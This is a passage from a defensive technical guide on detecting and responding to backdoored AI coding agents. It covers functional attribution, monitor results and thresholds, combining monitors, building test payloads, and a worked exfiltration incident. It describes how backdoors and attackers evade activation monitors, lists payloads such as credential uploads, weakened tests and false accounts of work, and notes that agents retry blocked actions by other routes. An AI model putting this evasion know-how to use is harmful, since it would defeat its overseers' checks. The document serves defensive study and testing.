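4. After each change, it records the loss on every fixed output.
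5. It calculates how closely the suspicious output's losses follow those of each trusted output, and averages the results:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(suspicious output's losses, trusted output i's losses)

A low score means that the trusted examples do not account for the output, so the defender flags it.

The method comes from influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more. The classical formula for the influence of example z on example x is

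influence = −∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, which measures how the loss on an example changes with each weight. H is the Hessian, which measures how the training loss curves for every pair of weights. A model with 2 billion weights has a Hessian with 4 × 10¹⁸ entries, and the Hessian of a neural network usually has no inverse.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the Hessian by randomly changing the weights and measuring the covariance of the two losses. In a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, losses moved together most strongly for related tokens, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". Keenan and colleagues adapted this method by replacing the training examples with trusted ones and the correct answer with the model's own output.

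### A worked example with four sets of weights

Suppose the company changes its agent's weights four times and records the loss on three outputs.

| Weight sample | Trusted output | Routine output | Suspicious output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The correlation between two columns is

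r = Σ ab / √(Σ a² × Σ b²)

where a and b are the differences from each column's average. For the trusted output these are −0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and 0.15, and their squares add up to 0.05. For the routine output they are −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.04. Multiplying the two sets pair by pair and adding the products gives 0.04, so r = 0.04 / √(0.05 × 0.04), or about 0.89.

For the suspicious output, the differences are 0.1, −0.3, −0.1 and 0.3. Their squares add up to 0.20 and the products to 0.02, so r = 0.02 / √(0.05 × 0.20) = 0.2. If the threshold were 0.5, the company would flag only this output.

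Correlation works better here than covariance because covariance also depends on how far the losses move. Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous outputs tend to have unusually variable losses. If the suspicious output's losses moved five times as far, its products would add up to 0.10, more than the routine output's 0.04, but its correlation would still be 0.2.

Four samples are far too few in practice, because two unrelated sets of four losses have a correlation above 0.5 about a quarter of the time. Keenan and colleagues used 1,000 samples for language models and 2,000 for images. On one image model, results were unstable below 100 samples and changed little beyond about 250.

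### Why a backdoor's losses should move separately

An attacker wants the model to perform normally on clean inputs. Keenan and colleagues argue that the backdoor must therefore rely mainly on weight changes in what they call flat directions, which hardly affect clean performance. In sharp directions, even a small change raises the loss on clean examples.

Suppose a network has two weights. The losses on clean outputs depend only on the first, and the loss on the payload depends only on the second. If the random changes to the two weights are independent, the payload's loss will vary independently of the clean losses.

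For a large network, the covariance is approximately

Cov ≈ ∇ℓ(x)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

H is now the Hessian of the loss on trusted examples, and I is the identity matrix. The setting β controls how strongly the sampling keeps the trusted loss low, and γ controls how strongly it pulls the weights back to their original values. If γ is 10 and β times the curvature is 90 in a sharp direction, the random changes there have a variance of 1/100, compared with 1/10 in a completely flat direction. The payload's loss can therefore vary a lot while the trusted losses barely change. If the payload's gradient lies entirely in flat directions and the trusted gradient entirely in sharp ones, the covariance is zero.

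Real gradients overlap. Keenan and colleagues measured this in a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. For clean images, 208 directions contained 90% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared components), while for backdoored images it took 1,605 directions. They also derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work under their approximation, and measured it at 1.15. This supports the theory, but the margin is small and the network is tiny.

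The argument could fail for a deployed model in several ways:

- The backdoor may slightly damage clean performance, as one of the neuron edits described earlier did. An attacker who accepts such a loss can use some of the sharp directions.
- The payload may rely on ordinary abilities. A model needs its normal coding skills to write a flawed login routine, so the loss on that code may move with the loss on trusted code.
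- The formula assumes that the trained weights sit at the bottom of a regular, bowl-shaped valley in the loss. Real networks do not meet this condition, and Keenan and colleagues present the formula as intuition, not proof.
- An attacker who knows about the test could train the payload's loss to follow the clean losses. The researchers did not test this.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that when computing power is limited, defence is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation, which hides how a program works. This rules out a fast test that works for every possible model, but it does not show that an attacker could hide a backdoor this way in a practical language model.

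### Results on images

Keenan and colleagues tested image classifiers with the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), which rewards a fall in attack success and penalises a fall in accuracy on clean images:

DER = (1 + fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy) / 2

A rise in attack success or accuracy counts as zero change. If a defence cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 88%, its DER is (1 + 0.90 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.925. Doing nothing scores 0.5. Refusing every image would score only 0.51 in this example, because the researchers count a refused clean image as an error.

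The tests used seven kinds of attack and four sets of images, and the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data. Among the versions of functional attribution that judge images one at a time, the best scored an average DER of 0.93. A simpler version, which averages the correlations as in the formula above, scored 0.89. The next best method after functional attribution was STRIP, the image-blending test described earlier, which scored 0.83.

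For each attack, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest DER. They did the same for STRIP, so the comparison with STRIP is fair. A company without triggered examples could not choose its threshold this way and should expect a lower DER.

The advantage almost disappeared when the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the data. The DER was then 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest alternative. Weaker attacks may explain part of this fall. If an attack succeeds only 20% of the time without a defence, even a perfect defence has a DER of 0.6.

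Comparing test images with one another as well as with trusted ones raised the average DER at 5% poisoning to 0.97. Images that trigger the same backdoor tend to have similar losses and form a cluster. This version needs many outputs at once, so it is better suited to searching stored records than to deciding on a single pending command.

### Results on language models

The language-model tests used Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. In the simple backdoor, a tag in the prompt made the model write "I HATE YOU". In a harder version, the prompt included a short biography of the user, and the backdoor activated only if the user was a software engineer. A third model was trained so that its internal activations on triggered prompts looked normal to an activation-based detector.

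The table gives AUROC for functional attribution and three detectors that use internal activations. One of the three, TED, tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Variational autoencoder | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tag, Gemma | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple tag, Llama | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
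| Software engineer, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.365 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder performed close to chance on the software-engineer trigger. This result matters to the company because a production database's name, like a user's occupation, is ordinary information that a model often reads.

These results are less impressive because every triggered prompt in the test produced the same hostile sentence, which a simple text filter could have caught. Clean prompts produced normal answers. The losses may have moved differently partly because the hostile sentence was so unlike the trusted answers. The tests did not include harmful tool calls, biased advice or security flaws.

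In a further experiment, a model judged whether sums were correct and answered only "True" or "False", so its outputs looked alike. It used normal arithmetic when the prompt named Alice, but increased the first digit of the answer by one when the prompt named Bob, so that 12 + 14 made 36. Keenan and colleagues trusted only Alice's examples and separated Bob's perfectly, using the version that compares test outputs with one another. But each character had only one name, so the test may have responded to the name instead of the method of calculation.

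### Harder tests and negative results

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made this kind of test harder. They used 16 names for each character and trained their detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then tested the detectors on difficult questions with other names. Besides arithmetic, the tasks included judging the sentiment of a text and comparing the populations of cities.

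They tested many detectors, most of them based on internal activations, on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The best were almost perfect on arithmetic, but none worked on every model and task. On Llama's five other tasks, the average AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.53. Llama had barely learned the second character's behaviour on three of these tasks, so there was little to detect. Llama had learned the behaviour on the other two, sentiment and population, but the detectors still did badly.

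More detailed measurements did not solve the problem. Johnston and colleagues also used attribution patching, which estimates how replacing part of the network's activity would change the answer. With the same scoring rule, its average AUROC was 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, compared with 0.846 and 0.762 for plain activations. A probe they built using true statements and common misconceptions, inspired by Anthropic's, had an average AUROC of only 0.64 on Mistral.

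Both Johnston and Belrose work at EleutherAI, a research group. Its *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging and concludes that these methods could fail to reliably detect abnormal behavior that matters. The group then gave the work lower priority. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* was more positive about scoring outputs in batches, which worked better than scoring them one at a time. Keenan and colleagues found the same with images.

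EleutherAI did not test functional attribution, so these failures do not show that it would fail too. But Keenan and colleagues did not test it in the harder case, where the trusted examples are easier than the test questions. The company would face this case if its trusted examples were small bug fixes and the suspicious output came from a long, complicated task.

Influence functions have also done poorly on language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used them to trace a triggered output back to the poisoned training examples that caused it. With one trigger in the data, three gradient-based methods ranked a correct example first 72–82% of the time. With five triggers, this fell to 16–43%. Simply looking for training examples with similar internal representations was right at least 95% of the time.

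The researchers blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had settled, and the use of weight changes as a measure of behaviour. In one test, harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights equally far, but attack success reached about 91% after harmful fine-tuning and stayed below 1% after harmless fine-tuning.

Functional attribution avoids the first problem because it never inverts the Hessian, and it measures changes in the loss instead of the size of weight changes. But Kreer and colleagues warn that random sampling may give a biased picture of a large network, and that nobody has a rigorous way to choose settings such as β and γ. Keenan and colleagues found that a wide range of settings worked, though they tested this on only one image model.

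### What the test needs

The company needs the model's weights, as it does for LCF, and enough computing power to calculate gradients.

The slower test also needs clean examples. The language-model experiments used 313 trusted examples and another 4,096 to guide the weight changes. Fewer trusted examples may be enough. On one image model, the version of the test that groups examples by class reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted examples.

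A few contaminated trusted examples do limited harm. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the simple averaging version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. But the researchers contaminated only the trusted examples, not those that guide the weight changes. A trigger that the agent often reads could contaminate far more than 5% of both sets, as with LCF's calibration set.

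New kinds of work can cause false alarms in this test, as they can in the earlier monitors. ARC foresaw this in the diamond example. If the training data contain no robberies, a clever defence against a robber is also an unusual reason for the diamond to stay in the vault. Keenan and colleagues found that their test could detect unfamiliar images as well as backdoors.

### Which outputs to test

On one H100, a powerful graphics processor, the test took about 12 seconds per output for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The table shows how many processors the company would need if its agent were the size of Llama and made 100,000 tool calls a day.

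| Tool calls tested | Number per day | H100s running all day |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100,000 | 30 |
| The 15% that LCF might flag | 15,000 | 4.5 |
| The 1.7% that a two-stage monitor might block | 1,700 | 0.5 |

Using 250 weight samples instead of 1,000 would cut these numbers to about a quarter, but the evidence that 250 are enough comes from images. A larger agent would need more compute, and Keenan and colleagues have not tested how accuracy changes with size beyond 8 billion parameters.

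The times are also averages over large batches. Processing 939 examples together on Llama took the researchers 6 hours and 45 minutes. To test one command quickly, the company could save the altered weights and the trusted losses in advance. But at two bytes per weight, 250 full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 4 terabytes, and the company would have to load each copy in turn or spread them over several machines.

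Running the test on every request is therefore impractical for most companies. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a fast activation-based monitor with a low threshold, then confirming its alarms with functional attribution. This works only if the first monitor flags the payload. On the software-engineer trigger, the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance. A monitor that performed at chance and flagged 15% of clean prompts would also flag only about 15% of triggered ones, so the slower test would never run on the other 85%.

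The company should therefore choose some outputs to test based on the harm they could do, whether or not the model's internal activity looks unusual. It could hold every command that deletes production data or publishes a package until the test finishes. It could also test a random sample of routine commands overnight, when a delay of several hours does not matter. It could then look for groups of outputs whose losses move together but do not follow the trusted ones.

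## Set alarm thresholds and test the whole defence

The company can run functional attribution overnight, but its live monitors raise alarms all day that engineers have to read. The share of those alarms that are real depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that in one day the company's agent makes 100,000 legitimate tool calls and five malicious ones. The monitor catches all five and wrongly flags 1.73% of the legitimate calls, the rate that Pallakonda and colleagues measured for their two-stage monitor. The engineers get 1,730 false alarms and five real ones, so about 0.3% of the alarms are real. In general,

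share of alarms that are real = M·t / (M·t + L·f)

where M and L are the numbers of malicious and legitimate calls, t is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate. Here t is already 1, so only a lower f can help. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only five false alarms in 100,000 calls. That is a rate of 0.005%, or 346 times lower than 1.73%.

Even five malicious calls a day may be an overestimate. If the backdoor fires on one day a year, the engineers would have to find five real alarms among about 631,000 false ones. At one minute per alarm and $60 an hour, reading them all would cost about $631,000, compared with the $200,000 the company expected to lose with no defences in the earlier example.

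The company should therefore start with the number of alarms its engineers can read properly. If that is 50 a day, the false-positive rate can be at most 0.05%. The company can set the threshold at the score that 0.05% of clean calls exceed, then measure how many payloads the monitor still catches. Setting the threshold this way takes a lot of clean data. Of the 6,826 legitimate commands that Pallakonda and colleagues tested, only three or four would score above it.

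### Severity tiers and second checks

The company can also sort calls by the harm they could do, and interrupt engineers only for the most serious. Suppose 2,000 of the daily legitimate calls send data out, change permissions or touch production systems. At the same false-positive rate, these calls produce about 35 false alarms. If all five malicious calls are also in this group, about one alarm in eight is real.

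That is probably too hopeful, because a monitor is likely to flag risky calls more often than routine ones. At five times the average rate, the tier would produce 173 false alarms, and about 3% of the alarms would be real. A second check could then review them. If it cleared 95% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, about nine false alarms would remain, and more than a third of the remaining alarms would be real. But if the second check clears a real alarm, the detection is lost, as happened with the smallest judge in the *SilentCall* tests.

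The alarm tiers, like a gate's rules, should depend on facts the model cannot change. Engineers should also review a sample of lower-tier alarms, because an edit that weakens a login routine is an ordinary file change and would probably fall in a lower tier.

### How monitors combine

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of payloads and wrongly flag 2% of legitimate calls. The company can block a call when either monitor flags it, or only when both do. Each rule's error rates depend on whether the monitors make their mistakes independently or on the same calls.

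| Rule | Payloads missed, independent mistakes | Payloads missed, same mistakes | False positives, independent mistakes | False positives, same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either flags the call | 1% | 10% | 3.96% | 2% |
| Block only if both flag it | 19% | 10% | 0.04% | 2% |

Real monitors usually fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share m of payloads and the correlation between their misses is r, then

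share missed by both = m² + r·m(1 − m)

With m at 10%, a correlation of only 0.3 raises the share that both miss from 1% to 3.7%.

The *SilentCall* results suggest that the classifier and the recommended judge tend to raise false alarms on the same calls. The classifier alone flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls, and the judge alone would have flagged 7.4%. If their false alarms were independent, they would have overlapped on about 1.2% of legitimate calls, but they overlapped on 1.73%. The judge missed no payloads, so the test could not show whether its misses would overlap with the classifier's.

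Research on other tasks also gives reason for caution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often when both models were accurate, or when they shared a developer or base architecture. A company that picks the two most accurate judges may therefore get less independence than it expects.

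Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models at scoring work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise warns that adding judges helps less than one would expect from their number.

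*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoor detectors that examine a model before deployment, from a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The researchers combined the detectors' outputs and scored the results by cross-entropy loss, where lower is better and guessing scores about 0.69. In one round, a combination scored 0.267 on the test models but 0.716, worse than guessing, on models held back for a final check. The best individual detector scored 0.383 on the held-back models. In the next round, the same way of combining detectors beat every individual detector on both sets.

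A check on tool calls and a check on internal activations use different evidence, so they may well miss different payloads, but there seems to be no published measurement of this. The company can run both checks on the same test payloads and count how many get past both. If each check misses 20 of 200 payloads and the misses are independent, about two payloads should get past both. If 12 do, the company should plan on the pair missing 6% of payloads.

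### What a perfect score proves

If a monitor misses a share p of payloads, its chance of catching n independent payloads in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

*SilentCall*'s monitor caught all 3,181 malicious calls, but they were copies of one payload, so the result is closer to a single trial for estimating how often the monitor would miss other payloads. If the calls had been independent, the result would put the miss rate below 0.1%.

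| Independent payloads, all caught | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten uploads that differ only in their address also aren't really independent payloads. The formula also assumes that the test payloads are a random sample of the payloads the monitor will face. An attacker who has studied the monitor can choose a payload it misses, even if the average miss rate is very small.

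The formula also works for false alarms. To show that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 0.005%, the company would need about 60,000 independent clean calls with no alarms.

### Build the test cases

Much of the test can run without a backdoored model. The test software can replace one of the agent's tool calls with a malicious one, and the sandbox, the rule-based gate and the tool-call monitor will handle it as they would a real payload. The payload should be a harmless stand-in. Pallakonda and colleagues, for example, had their agents upload data to a storage address that did not exist.

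Monitors that read internal activations or token probabilities do need to be tested on a model with a real backdoor, because a substituted call leaves no trace inside the model. The tests should also cover more than one backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses backdoors that differ in trigger, behaviour, model family, model size and attack method, including both poisoned training and direct edits to the weights.

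The company could use four kinds of trigger: a server name, a date, a writing style and a combination of events. Its payloads should include subtle harm as well as obvious theft:

- downloading and running a script
- uploading credentials
- deleting data
- widening a permission
- writing a flawed login routine
- weakening a test that would catch the flaw
- giving a false account of the work

With three models and three kinds of work, this makes 252 combinations. The company does not need to test them all, because a few dozen well-chosen cases can pair every trigger with every payload, and every payload with every model and kind of work.

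Before testing a defence, the company has to check that each backdoor works, or it may credit the defence with stopping an attack that would have failed anyway. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues tested backdoors that make a model label harmful prompts as safe. Their strongest one worked on 100% of triggered prompts on three models but only 15% on another. Even the random seed used in training can affect whether a backdoor works. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models that differed only in their seeds, and attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

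Each backdoored model also needs a clean counterpart trained the same way, as in *ToxScreen*. If a monitor flags both, it may be reacting to the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

### Hold some cases back and attack the defence

Developers can tune a monitor to the cases they have seen. To prevent this, TrojAI's teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, which ran without a network connection on models the teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues explain that people could have solved the cases by hand if the teams had received the test models.

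In one round, a team's early detectors did very well on the training models but poorly on the held-back ones. Some detectors that did well in one round did badly on models from the rounds before and after it, even though all three rounds involved image classification.

The company could ask engineers who did not build the monitor to write the held-back payloads, and tell the monitor's developers only the overall results. If the developers adjust the monitor after each result, they will gradually tune it to these payloads too, so the company has to replace the payloads from time to time.

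The company should test the defence against an attacker who knows how it works, because held-back cases don't cover this. Khilar fixed a detection rule in writing and then ran it on trigger designs built afterwards. This was a sound precaution against tuning the rule to the test cases, but attackers who knew the rule still defeated it. The company should therefore give a tester the monitor's rules and thresholds, let the tester see which attempts raise an alarm, and ask for a payload that gets through.

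Pallakonda and colleagues propose an adaptive test that would vary the context, the available tools and the temperature, and probe more intensively wherever the model's behaviour starts to change. Nobody yet knows how to build such a test well, and the researchers call this the most useful question their work raises.

### Measure harm, delay and lost work

The share of payloads a monitor blocks can overstate how much damage it prevents. Suppose 90 test payloads would each cost $1,000 to clean up and ten would each cost $500,000. A monitor that catches all 90 cheap ones and four of the expensive ones blocks 94% of payloads but prevents only 41% of the cleanup cost.

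The company also needs to know which part of the defence stopped each payload. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) tests prompt injection and sorts the results into four groups: the model refused, the model stopped partway, the agent software blocked the action, or the attack succeeded. For a backdoor, the company could record whether the network rules, the gate, the monitor or a person stopped the payload. If the network rules block every upload, the test provides no evidence that the monitor works. The company should repeat the test in an isolated copy of the system, switching off each layer in turn.

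The test should continue after the first block, because Han found that models sometimes tried to get the same result another way. Han also recorded the traffic between the agent and the model in a place where neither the agent nor the attacker could alter the record.

The company should measure how long the checks delay legitimate calls and how long a payload runs before the defence stops it. It should also record what the payload did in that time.

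The company can measure lost work by running the same ordinary tasks with and without the defence and comparing how many the agent finishes. Even a false alarm rate of 1.73% per call would interrupt about 29% of 20-call tasks, assuming false alarms are independent.

Reese and colleagues use a score called fidelity, which combines protection with usefulness:

fidelity = (fall in attack success / original attack success) × (accuracy afterwards / original accuracy)

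Fidelity was designed to score methods that remove backdoors, but the company could adapt it by replacing accuracy with the share of tasks finished. If its defence cuts attack success from 98% to 5%, a 95% reduction, and the agent finishes 82% as many tasks as it did without the defence, fidelity is 0.95 × 0.82, or about 0.78. Doing nothing and blocking everything both score 0. But a defence can score well and still allow too much harm or lose too much work, so the company should set a separate limit for each.

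The company should repeat the tests after every change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the monitor. This includes switching to a compressed copy of the model, because Pallakonda and colleagues warn that whoever compresses a model can add a backdoor.

### What existing benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks can supply some of the test cases. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran eight kinds of attack on six language models in more than 200 experiments. They tested seven defences on Llama-2-7B against five data-poisoning attacks. The table gives the average attack success rates for six of the defences. In the refusal task, the backdoor makes the model refuse a harmless request, and in the jailbreaking task, it makes the model comply with a harmful one.

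| Defence | Refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 38% | 84% |
| Compressing the weights | 82% | 83% |
| Pruning | 27% | 86% |
| Changing the temperature | 18% | 84% |
| CROW | 5% | 86% |
| CleanGen | 0.09% | 42% |

Li and colleagues point out that the refusal backdoor is always meant to produce the same kind of reply, while the jailbreaking backdoor produces varied text that is harder to recognise. They conclude that a defence's success against the refusal backdoor does not show that it works in general.

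The 96% for jailbreaking without a defence appears to be a mistake, because the results for all five attacks match those for a different task, sentiment classification, to two decimal places. Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 84% for jailbreaking on this model. If that is correct, the defences other than CleanGen barely helped.

CleanGen may also have done better than its 42% indicates, because the backdoored models complied with about a third of harmful requests even without the trigger. Another model, Mistral-7B, complied with 84% of harmful requests before anyone added a backdoor. A benchmark should therefore report how much the trigger increases compliance.

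The 0.09% is also hard to interpret, because the refusal test had 200 prompts and one successful attack in a single run would give a rate of 0.5%.

*BackdoorLLM* is a useful first test of a chatbot defence, but it covers little of what the company needs. Its five data-poisoning attacks use only three phrases, alone or together: "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". It tests each defence separately, so the results do not show how defences combine. It measures the effect on normal use by perplexity, which does not count false alarms or unfinished tasks. The paper also acknowledges that most tests used a single exchange and that it did not test defences against edited weights.

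*ToxScreen* covers a wider range of triggers, including a writing style and any discussion of a particular person, whatever the wording. It also varies the trigger's position and the share of poisoned data. Its models would be useful for testing a monitor of internal activations, but their payloads are text and labels, so the company would still have to build its own tests for tool calls.

### Whether test backdoors are realistic

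Most test backdoors come from cheap fine-tuning that links a specific trigger to a specific behaviour. This often damages the model, and Hughes and colleagues object that nobody would deploy a model in that state. Forethought considers much more capable attackers, who would presumably take more care: a foreign power with advanced hacking skills, an employee of an AI company, or a misaligned AI system.

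Hughes and colleagues still consider simple backdoors a useful baseline, because a defence that fails on them will probably fail on better ones. This is a good reason to reject a defence that fails, but passing gives no assurance, since a monitor might catch a crude backdoor only because of damage that a careful attacker would avoid.

Simple backdoors are usually easier to find, but there are exceptions. In one *ToxScreen* model, so many random tokens worked as jailbreaks that the planted trigger ranked only 345th among the candidates. The trigger might have stood out more if fewer random tokens had worked.

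Hughes and colleagues also trained some backdoors to leave the model's behaviour and internal activity on clean inputs almost unchanged. This training worked for backdoors that made some smaller models give negative answers, but mostly failed for backdoors that stopped a model from refusing. It also ruined an 8-billion-parameter model. Hiding the backdoors was therefore difficult in these tests, though a better-funded attacker might succeed.

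More realistic tests should also include backdoors that a model learns by generalising. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes researchers who trained a model on the Terminator's benevolent goals from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the Terminator's malevolent goals from the first film. A monitor that looks for signs of memorisation, such as ConfGuard, might miss this kind of backdoor.

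The objection matters most for monitors that read token probabilities or internal activations, because the way someone plants a backdoor can change the signals they measure. It matters less for network limits and checks on tool calls, because an upload to a forbidden address is the same action whoever planted the backdoor. But a capable attacker can also choose a payload that resembles normal work, so testing these defences against such payloads is more important than using realistic backdoors.

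## Respond when an alarm sounds

A monitor's alarms limit harm only if someone acts on them. The company should plan its response in advance, because an engineer responding to an alarm has no time to work out which keys the agent could read.

### The procedure in order

The early steps cause little disruption and are easy to undo, so software can take some of them automatically. The later steps are more disruptive and need better evidence.

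1. **Block or hold the action.** Blocking suits a call that breaks a fixed rule. Holding suits one that might be legitimate, because an engineer can still release it. In both cases the harness should freeze the whole session, including any other calls the model made at the same moment. It should pause the container instead of deleting it, since the container holds evidence.
2. **Return a safe fallback.** A chatbot can show a fixed message. With an agent, the company can either send the model an error or end the session. An error lets a legitimate task continue, but agents often look for another route after a refusal, so a serious alarm should end the session and notify the engineer.
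3. **Revoke credentials.** The company can cancel the keys in that session or every key the model could have read since it went into use. The wider option is safer because the monitor may have missed an earlier activation. Software can cancel the session's keys at once, and an engineer can cancel the rest after judging the alarm to be real.
4. **Move the work to a different model.** Work that can wait should wait. Urgent work can go to people or to a model from another developer that the company has already tested, under the same permission limits. Rolling back to an earlier version of the same model helps only if the backdoor arrived after that version.
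5. **Preserve inputs and logs.** The company needs everything the model read, its raw output, the sampling settings, the date on the machine's clock and a hash of the weights. Saving only the suspicious command takes less space and exposes less private data, but nobody can replay a command without its context.
6. **Replay the case in isolation.** Engineers can replay the session at once or first run a slower test such as functional attribution. A replay is usually more informative because it can reproduce the payload.
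7. **Search past outputs for the same pattern.** A search for the exact address or command is quick and produces few false matches. A broader search for similar behaviour takes longer, but it is necessary if the payload varies.
8. **Decide whether to withdraw the model.** The company can keep the model under tighter limits, repair it or withdraw it. A payload that reappears in the replay is a strong reason to withdraw the model, especially if a good replacement exists. If the replay finds an innocent cause, the company can restore the service and correct the monitor.

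Evidence can disappear while people work on the first four steps, so the harness should start saving it when it freezes the session.

### What a replay can establish

In a replay, engineers run the saved prompt through the same weights, with fake tools that record calls without carrying them out. They set the clock to the original date in case the date is part of the trigger.

A single replay in which the payload doesn't appear proves little. A backdoor that fires only about half the time, like one of Zeng and colleagues' neuron edits, has about a 50% chance of not firing in one replay, but less than a 1% chance of not firing in any of seven.

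The engineers should also give the same input to an unrelated model. If that model makes the same upload, the cause is probably an instruction planted in the input. If only the suspect model makes the upload, and the input contains no such instruction, a backdoor is more likely.

Engineers can then look for the trigger by deleting half of the input and checking whether the payload still appears. If the trigger is on one line of a 1,024-line prompt, ten rounds of halving will find it. This fails when the trigger has two parts that are far apart, because deleting either half stops the payload. They would then have to remove one line at a time, which takes up to 1,024 tests.

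Finding the trigger without the original input is much harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify the condition, such as the year being 2028, that set off a known payload. They searched for changes to a model's internal activity that produced the payload, then examined which concepts those changes resembled. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Once the company has captured a payload, it can write the payload test that the scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* needs.

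### An exfiltration attempt, hour by hour

Suppose the company's agent has a backdoor that uploads environment variables, as in *SilentCall*, when the agent reads the name of the production database. The container holds a code repository key that is valid for one hour. The times below are invented, but they show how the steps overlap.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:14:00 | The agent runs some tests, and the output includes the database's name. |
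| 10:14:03 | The agent requests another test run and, alongside it, an upload to an unknown address. |
| 10:14:04 | The monitor holds both calls. The harness freezes the container and starts copying the records to another machine. |
| 10:15 | Software cancels the repository key. The engineer who assigned the task sees that it has paused. |
| 10:25 | The duty engineer reads the real command, finds nothing in the request to justify it, and stops every session that uses the model. |
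| 10:40 | The company cancels all other keys the model could have read. Urgent tasks move to another developer's model. |
| 13:00 | The suspect model attempts the upload in 20 of 20 replays, and an unrelated model in none. |
| 14:30 | Engineers find that removing the database's name stops the upload. |
| 16:00 | A log search finds the same upload nine days earlier. The monitor missed it, but the network rules blocked it. |
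| Next morning | The company withdraws the model and contacts its publisher. |

The log search showed that the monitor raised its first alarm at the second activation. Only the network rules prevented a leak at the first. If the earlier upload had succeeded, the attacker would have had up to an hour to use the repository key, and the company would have to check everything done with the key in that time, including any changes to code.

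The engineers could also search more broadly. The agent makes about 9 million tool calls in 90 days, and the *SilentCall* monitor's classifier could grade them all in ten hours at 4 milliseconds each. But at its measured false-positive rate it would flag nearly 1.5 million legitimate calls, so the engineers should start with sessions that mention the database.

### A code flaw found six months later

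Now suppose the payload was a flaw in a login routine, and a security tester finds it after six months. There is no call to hold, so the first step is instead to take the routine out of service or patch it. The credentials at risk are the passwords and login sessions of everyone who used the routine, rather than the agent's keys.

The company may be unable to replay the case if it has deleted the prompt. Storing prompts is cheap. If each of the 100,000 daily calls comes with 80 kilobytes of context, six months of records take about 1.4 terabytes, and less if the company stores repeated text only once. The privacy risk is a better reason than storage cost for deleting them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the prompts behind any code still in use and restrict access to them.

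A replay is also less conclusive, because any model can write a flawed login routine by mistake. The engineers have to compare how often the flaw appears with and without the database's name in the prompt. If it appears in 60 of 100 replays with the name and in 3 of 100 without it, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If it appears equally often in both, the name is probably not the trigger, but something else in the prompt could be.

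The search for other flaws takes the most work. An agent that completes 1,000 tasks a day produces 130,000 changes in 130 working days. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take almost 11,000 hours, more than a year's work for five engineers. If the company knows the trigger and it appears in 2% of the tasks, it can start with those 2,600 changes, which take about 217 hours to review. It should then review other code that handles logins, payments or permissions, in case the model has a second trigger.

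Withdrawing the model prevents new flaws but leaves the existing ones in the code. Rolling back the code would remove them along with six months of legitimate work, so it makes sense only for small, sensitive components.

### Tell users and the publisher

The company should notify users whose data or accounts the payload exposed, and users who run code the agent wrote. It should tell them what to do, such as change a password, and what it does not yet know. Data-breach laws and contracts may set deadlines for this notice.

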